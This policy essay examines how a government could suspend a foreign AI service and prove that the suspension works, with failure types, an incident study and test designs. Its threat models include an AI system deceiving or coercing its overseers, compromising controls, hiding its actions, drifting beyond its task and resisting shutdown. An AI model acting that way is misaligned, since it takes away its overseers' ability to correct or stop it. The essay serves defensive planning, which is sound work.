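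Officials should contact the parent company while they prepare the orders. If they first waited 1 hour 15 minutes for its chief executive and then gave the company 90 minutes to act, they would lose 2 hours 45 minutes, more than the whole reserve. The parent may still be the best source of help, but the schedule cannot depend on it.

### Nine kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | What makes it less likely |
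|---|---|---|
| No effect | Italy's order against DeepSeek | Binding orders to intermediaries |
| Partial stop | Private copies of DeepSeek's model; Grok inside X | An inventory and orders to user organisations |
| Late stop | Agents do their damage before anyone identifies them | Monitoring and orders drafted in advance |
| Too broad | Fable's worldwide withdrawal; Piracy Shield's blocks | A human check and precise targets |
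| Unsafe halt | A hospital loses a model it relies on, with no substitute | Fallbacks and a staged stop |
| Reversal by the parent | X's move to Cloudflare | Local controls and repeated tests |
| Retaliation | China's export control after the Dutch order | Alternative suppliers and stocks |
| Forged or abusive order | An intruder enters a false block, or a minister targets a critic | Authentication, written reasons and court review |
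| No safe restart | Officials cannot tell whether the fault is gone | Preserved evidence and agreed conditions |

Preventing one failure can cause another. A human check reduces overblocking but takes time. A staged stop protects hospitals but gives a hostile parent longer to move its traffic abroad. The right balance depends on the danger. If an agent is altering patients' records, officials should probably accept a broad stop for a few hours, then narrow it. For a privacy complaint, they can accept that some people will keep using the service.

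Some AI systems are stopped late because nobody knows which system is responsible. Hugging Face halted the July 2026 intrusion with its defences, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Even with a perfect shutdown law, a government could not have suspended the system within 24 hours of the attack, because it would not have known whom to order, and could only have helped the victims defend themselves.

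Several failures can also share one cause. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why gentler measures might not work: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the AI system has compromised the controls, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the situation is out of control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so planners should not assume that the failures are independent and very unlikely to occur together. At least one means of checking and stopping the system should not depend on any computer the system can reach.

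A suspension also has to stay in effect. In July 2013 an unattended train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped. A suspended AI service likewise needs continued testing, because the parent company can move to a new network days later.

None of the seven cases involved a forged shutdown order, but attackers have targeted safety systems before. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A national channel for shutdown orders would attract similar attacks, so recipients should confirm unusual orders with the official's duty office through a second channel.

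### When nobody stops the system in time

Perez describes six scenarios in which a stop fails. In one, an AI agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent does not reverse the sales. He suggests that the law require a delay before certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement. A government could impose this delay on banks in its own country even if the agent runs abroad.

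Two other scenarios concern physical equipment. In one, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account, which is why Perez wants a manual control that anyone present can use. In the other, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, so a government would need emergency water as well as a shutdown order.

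In his fourth scenario, a system gets past a safeguard and uses a dangerous capability to cause a catastrophe. The evidence that would justify a stop may become scarcer as the danger grows, since a capable system can hide what it is doing. In the fifth, an assistant drifts beyond its task in small steps, none of which would justify an order. Officials could address this by limiting an agent's total spending or access, rather than judging each action separately.

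The last scenario comes from aviation, where pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable but do so in only about 3% of such approaches. People may fail to stop even when they have the power and a duty to do so. A minister who fears being wrong may similarly wait for more evidence before the 24-hour clock starts. A rule requiring officials to decide within a few hours of a credible warning, and to record their reasons if they do nothing, would make such delays harder.

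Perez's study of past incidents suggests that inaction is common. He took 1,480 reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. He removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. He settled most disagreements between the models by rules fixed in advance and decided some of the hardest cases himself.

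Something interrupted the system in only 241 cases:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Public authorities therefore accounted for 99 stops, or about 8% of all incidents. Platforms and cloud providers stopped fewer than 3%, though a government facing a foreign owner would often depend on them. The published results do not separate foreign from domestic owners, so they cannot show how often governments succeeded against foreign ones.

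In the other 972 cases, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that somebody could have used an existing means of stopping it in 340 of them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but required something that was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

That division depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap. He chose the rule because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove such content. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system. When Perez rechecked 24 cases chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five. The database is also biased, because it is less likely to include a system that someone stopped before it did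 harm.

Perez concludes that stopping AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem, but his figures for autonomous systems suggest that the obstacle there is mostly technical. Among 35 such systems for which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the legal authority. Most of the 30 were vehicles or robots. Only six were software agents, too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping the kind of agent that worries legislators now. Only two of the 1,213 incidents included resistance to shutdown. One involved a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other involved Grok.

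## How a government could show that its suspension works

Perez could count how often somebody stopped a harmful AI system in the past, but a government that has never suspended a foreign system has no record of its own. It can pass a law, connect the internet providers and install switches in data centres without knowing whether any of it would work outside working hours. It has to run tests to find out before an emergency, and each test has to match a particular claim.

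| What the government has to show | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The order is lawful and authentic | An independent lawyer checks a completed order against the statute; recipients accept a genuine order and reject a forged one |
| It reaches everyone who has to act | Every intermediary confirms receipt, and an auditor finds none missing from the inventory |
| Service stops within 24 hours | Timed measurements, starting at the official's decision |
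| The parent company cannot restore it | Testers playing the parent try for several days and fail |
| Essential services carry on | Hospitals and banks work a full shift on their fallbacks |
| The government can undo it | The service returns, and no block remains on it or on unrelated sites |

A suspension can pass some of these tests and still be useless, as when Italy's order reached DeepSeek but the website stayed up.

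### Five tests, from a desk to the whole country

The cheapest test is a desk exercise. Officials, lawyers and engineers work through an invented incident, such as an AI agent altering patients' records, and decide at each step whom they would call and what they would sign. This can reveal gaps in the law and disputes about who is responsible, like the one between Italian regulators over what kind of service DeepSeek was. But it doesn't test whether the suspension would work if the people needed were asleep, unavailable or unwilling to help.

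In a message drill, the duty office sends practice orders to every intermediary at an unannounced hour. It records how many recipients authenticate the order and put an engineer on the line, and how long they take. It should also send a few forged orders, because a recipient who quickly obeys every message would also obey a fake one.

For the next test, the government needs a service that nobody depends on. It could rent servers abroad and set up a small chatbot with its own app, several domain names, a content delivery network, a copy at a cloud reseller and an agent with access to a dummy mailbox. Officials would then order the intermediaries to cut off the chatbot, while a separate team plays the parent company and keeps moving it to new addresses.

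A live suspension interrupts a real AI service. It can cover the whole country, or it can be short and partial, such as a half-hour suspension for one internet provider's customers.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Powers and roles fit together on paper | Whether anyone answers the phone or any control works |
| Message drill | Orders reach people who can recognise a forgery | Whether those people would act, and how long the work takes |
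| Block of a test service | The controls work, even when somebody moves the service | Whether they work on a large service, and whether firms would cut off a big customer |
| Short live suspension of part of the service | The controls work on the real service, and officials can reverse them | Whether other providers would manage it, and how hospitals would cope for longer |
| Full live suspension | The whole chain worked once | Whether it would work again after the parent has changed its network or begun to resist |

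The exercises that the British amendment NC12 would have required of data centres could have taken any of these forms.

### Why the parent company should not help

A live test is much easier if the parent company takes part, because its engineers can supply a complete list of addresses, block the country from their own control plane and restore service afterwards. But such a test only shows that the company can suspend its own service, which Anthropic had already shown in June 2026. The government needs to know what happens when those engineers do nothing or work against it.

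A test can be too easy even if the parent company stays passive, because in a real suspension the company might resist. Brazil's block on X held for more than two weeks, until the company moved its traffic to Cloudflare. A half-hour test would miss this kind of failure, so the test needs to run for days, with someone playing a company that keeps trying to get around the suspension.

Those testers should start with the parent company's advantages. The European Commission's rules for simulated attacks on banks, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), let a small team inside the bank give stuck testers a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them go on to the next stage. A government could likewise give its testers an administrator account for the test service and a list of the addresses its providers have blocked.

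The parent company can help test a suspension by having its engineers abroad try to restart an in-country model that local staff have stopped. However, a company that wants to stay in the market has a reason not to try very hard, because officials who believe the suspension works may ask the company for nothing more. Independent testers should therefore also try to restart the model.

### Measuring what is left

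A government has to test the suspension on all the large fixed and mobile networks, in several regions, because internet providers apply the same order unevenly. An error message on an official's office computer is evidence about only one network. The tests also have to use each provider's own DNS resolver, a foreign resolver, and a few popular VPNs.

The tests also have to cover different types of account, since a free user, a paying subscriber, a business that connects its software directly to the model and a reseller's customer may each reach the model by a different route. Testers should send a question from each account and check for an answer, because a web page can load when the model behind it is off, and an installed app can work when the web page is blocked.

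Officials should send the same question from abroad for comparison. If it fails there too, the service may have broken down rather than been suspended. They should also check that unrelated sites sharing the service's addresses still load. To check whether agents have stopped, officials can give one a slow task in a dummy mailbox before the suspension and see whether it keeps sending emails afterwards.

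Amnezia (2026), which makes a VPN popular in Russia, uses similar comparisons to recognise government shutdowns. It looks for a fall in traffic that lasts more than an hour, covers several telecom operators and regions, and affects its free and paying users at the same time. When several of these signs coincide, a fault at one operator or in Amnezia's paid service is unlikely to be the cause. A government can use the same reasoning to confirm that its suspension worked.

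Officials also need to decide whether to measure the number of users or the amount of use. Russia began slowing YouTube down in September 2024 without formally blocking it. By February 2025 traffic had fallen by 80%, but the number of Russian users had only fallen from 96 million in March 2024 to just under 90 million, according to OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025). Remaining access was therefore about 20% by traffic and over 90% by users. For an AI system, the number of requests or completed tasks is usually the better measure, since one business customer can do as much with it as thousands of occasional visitors.

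Suppose a government has measured how much use survives in each of the four types of deployment:

| Deployment | Share of use before | Share that survives | Contribution to residual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Resold | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| In-country | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Customer-run | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.25% |

Residual access in this invented case is 18.25%, so the suspension would fail if the government had set a cap of 10%. Customer-run copies account for more than a quarter of the remaining use, up from a twentieth of the original use. Even if all those customers obeyed an order to stop, the total would fall only to 13.25%. To get below 10%, the government would also have to improve the network block.

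The total depends on figures that officials may not have. The parent knows how use of the system divides between the four types, but it may not share this, and nobody may know how many private copies exist. If customers ran 10% of the use themselves and the remote share were 55%, residual access would be 22.25%. The zero for in-country deployment could also be too low. If the parent sent those users to its servers abroad, and a fifth of their use got past the network block, the total would rise from 18.25% to 20.25%. A government should therefore publish a range instead of a single figure.

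### How many successes are enough

One successful test is weak evidence of reliability, because a suspension procedure that fails 10% of the time will still pass a single test nine times out of ten. Its chance of passing 29 independent tests in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so after 29 tests without a failure, officials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Supporting a rate below 5% takes 59 tests, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. In general, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes n tests without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

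If a government tests its suspension once a year, it would need 29 years of tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Three annual successes only rule out failure rates above 63% at the same level of confidence. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support a rate below 10% from 29 to 46. Even a rate below 10% is a modest target by industrial standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, grades safety functions by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when needed. For functions that plants seldom use, the lowest of its four grades covers probabilities from 1% to 10%.

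The tests also have to be independent. If the duty office sends 29 practice orders to the same engineer on one afternoon, it learns little more than it would from one order. The tests should vary in hour, staff and network, and include nights and holidays.

Officials can collect evidence faster by testing the steps separately, but each step then has to be very reliable. Suppose a suspension needs five independent steps to succeed: signing the order, delivering it, blocking the service, cancelling agents' credentials and checking the result. If each step works 95% of the time, all five work only 77% of the time. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each step has to work about 99% of the time, and supporting that figure for one step takes 299 tests without a failure.

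Adding a backup often costs less than making a single step nearly perfect. If a secure channel and a separate team with telephones each deliver orders 95% of the time, both will fail only 0.25% of the time, provided that their failures are unrelated. A power cut that disabled both the channel and the telephones would break that assumption.

#### How often to test

Equipment that sits idle can break without anyone noticing, so engineers use proof tests, which are regular checks for hidden faults. If a device develops such faults at a constant rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, its average probability of failure on demand is approximately λT/2. The chance that the device has failed rises from almost zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. An emergency can come at any time in between, so the average chance is half of λT.

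If a secure line to an internet provider fails unnoticed once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 a year. With one test a year, the probability that the line is dead when officials need it is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it falls to about 0.4%.

The approximation assumes that λT is small, that each test finds every fault and that staff repair faults at once. If the monthly test finds only 80% of faults, the other 20% can stay hidden until a more thorough test. With a thorough test every five years, those hidden faults alone add 0.02 × 5 / 2, or 5 percentage points. The line would then be slightly less reliable than one that gets a single thorough test each year. Frequent message drills therefore cannot replace occasional tests of the actual block.

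The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but computer systems often break when somebody changes them. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), which summarises a seminar for financial officials and firms, lists IT changes as the source of 38% of the major incidents that banks report. A government should repeat the relevant tests whenever a provider replaces its equipment or the AI company changes its delivery network, even if it last ran them a week ago.

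### What banks have learned from live tests

European banks already let outsiders attack their working systems as a test. More than 100 such tests had taken place across the EU by April 2023, mostly voluntarily, according to the European Central Bank's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made them compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least every three years. About 80 banking groups had received notice of this duty by March 2026.

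The testers spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets. Most staff do not know about the test, since knowing would make them more alert than usual. According to the Commission's regulation, testing live systems can crash them, damage them or expose data. The bank must therefore assess the dangers beforehand, including those to the wider financial system, and the testers must remove their tools afterwards. A public authority follows every stage and certifies that the test met the rules.

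Live tests find problems that paperwork misses. At the Eurofi seminar, a Danish official said that attacks on working systems gave insights traditional tests could not. British regulators, who use a similar method, keep finding gaps in banks' basic defences, particularly late software updates and weak control over who can log in, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. These banks are among the most closely supervised firms in the world, so a new system for suspending AI services would probably do worse in its first tests.

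Realistic tests cost more, so supervisors use them selectively. In 2024 the European Central Bank (2024) asked 109 banks how they would recover if a cyberattack damaged their main databases. All answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery, prove that it had worked and receive inspectors. The central bank concluded that the banks had plans but needed to improve them.

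Danmarks Nationalbank's *Strengthened preparedness for cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Danish exercise that tested how firms depend on each other. In the scenario, someone had tampered with the records of who owned which securities, and trading had to stop. Authorities and 11 private firms first planned their response and then practised it in real time. They found that no firm could recover alone and that the firms had to act in the right order, so they agreed to write a joint playbook. Restoring an AI service could involve the same problem, since an app store, a cloud host and a payment firm may each wait for another to act first.

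The bank tests are also relevant to whether essential services could continue. DORA requires financial firms to test their plans for leaving an important technology supplier. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes an ongoing test of the loss of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. But none of these exercises tests a government against a supplier that is trying to stay connected. Banks take part to protect themselves, and their suppliers generally want them to succeed.

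### Russia's isolation drills

Russia has tested something closer to a suspension without the foreign company's help. A 2019 law requires drills at least once a year in which the authorities disconnect the Russian internet from the rest of the world. Meduza's *Russia’s federal censorship agency plans routine tests disconnecting the Russian internet* (2024) reports at least three drills, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Experts considered the earlier drills unsuccessful and shorter than planned, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’*.

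The December 2024 drill had more effect. People in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to Google, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram. The disruption in Dagestan lasted about 24 hours, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks, but the published reports do not give the time from the order to the first effect. Local media reported that VPNs did not work either, but the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda found a few that did, according to TechSpot.

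The regulator, Roskomnadzor, wanted to find out which Russian systems relied on networks abroad, according to Xataka On's *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain*. Some did, as citizens discovered when parts of Yandex, a Russian internet company, stopped working too. A desk exercise could easily have missed this, since Yandex looks like a domestic service.

The drill is good evidence that a state can block foreign services on a large scale without their owners' help. It is weaker evidence that a state can stop one AI system, because cutting off everything foreign requires no precision. Russian law also makes telecom operators install equipment that lets the regulator block traffic centrally, an advantage that few democracies have or would want. A local provider told its customers during the drill that it could not influence the outage. Most other governments would have to test whether each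 provider obeys.

Russia's central bank wrote to financial firms about the drill on 13 November, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*, so they had several weeks to prepare. The warning was sensible, but it meant the drill could not show how banks would cope with a sudden disconnection.

### Shutdown tests in industry

Refineries and chemical plants have long compromised between realism and safety when testing emergency valves. An emergency valve may stay open for years and then have to close within seconds. Closing it fully would stop production, so operators often close it only partway while the plant is running. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely and hold back the pressure. Operators test full closure when the plant is down for maintenance.

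Briefly suspending an AI service on one provider's network is a partial test, like moving a valve partway. An AI service has no annual maintenance shutdown for a full test, but one could be run before anyone depends on the service. Before an in-country or resold deployment opens to the public, the authorities could require the company to load it with artificial traffic and let local staff stop it completely. They could do the same with a new version of the model before customers switch to it.

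The Chernobyl accident shows the danger of careless tests. In April 1986, operators there were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started, and they had disabled several safety systems to do so. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the power, and the reactor exploded. A suspension test is far less dangerous, but officials should likewise never switch off a hospital's fallback to make a test easier to run.

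### Whether a live test is worth its cost

Russia's later shutdowns show how much a broad block can disrupt. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) describes months of partial outages that affected card payments, bank transfers and taxi apps. *Russia’s internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, September 2026) reports that some residents received drone alerts only after a strike, or not at all. When the authorities cut mobile internet, they now keep a list of approved services available, including banks and government websites (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*). Suspending one AI service would do much less damage, but even a half-hour suspension could matter if a hospital's software depended on that service.

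Drills can also become a cover for censorship. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Roskomnadzor had probably chosen Muslim-majority regions with a history of unrest so that it could cut off services like Telegram there if unrest returned. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) describes the later outages as a way to test and introduce a national system in which people can reach only approved sites. A law on AI suspension should therefore authorise tests separately from emergencies, limit their length and frequency, and forbid them around elections. It should also compensate people and firms that lose money in a test, because there is no danger to justify the interruption.

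Secrecy makes a test more realistic but more dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to tell hospitals and other essential users the date in advance, but let the intermediaries learn of the test only when the order arrives. A small control team should be able to end the test immediately if something goes wrong.

Somebody other than the suspending authority should judge the result. Roskomnadzor said its exercises had no effect on ordinary users, but people in Dagestan lost some of their most common apps for a day. An independent auditor could publish how long the suspension took, the range for how much access remained, and how many unrelated sites were affected. The list of gaps should stay confidential until engineers have closed them, because the parent company would also read a published list.

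A full live suspension of a widely used service is hard to justify as a routine test, because it would interrupt millions of people to record one success when dozens are needed. Monthly message drills and a test service that moves to new addresses several times a year would provide far more evidence with little disruption to the public. One short live suspension a year, on a different network each time, would then check whether the results hold for the real service.
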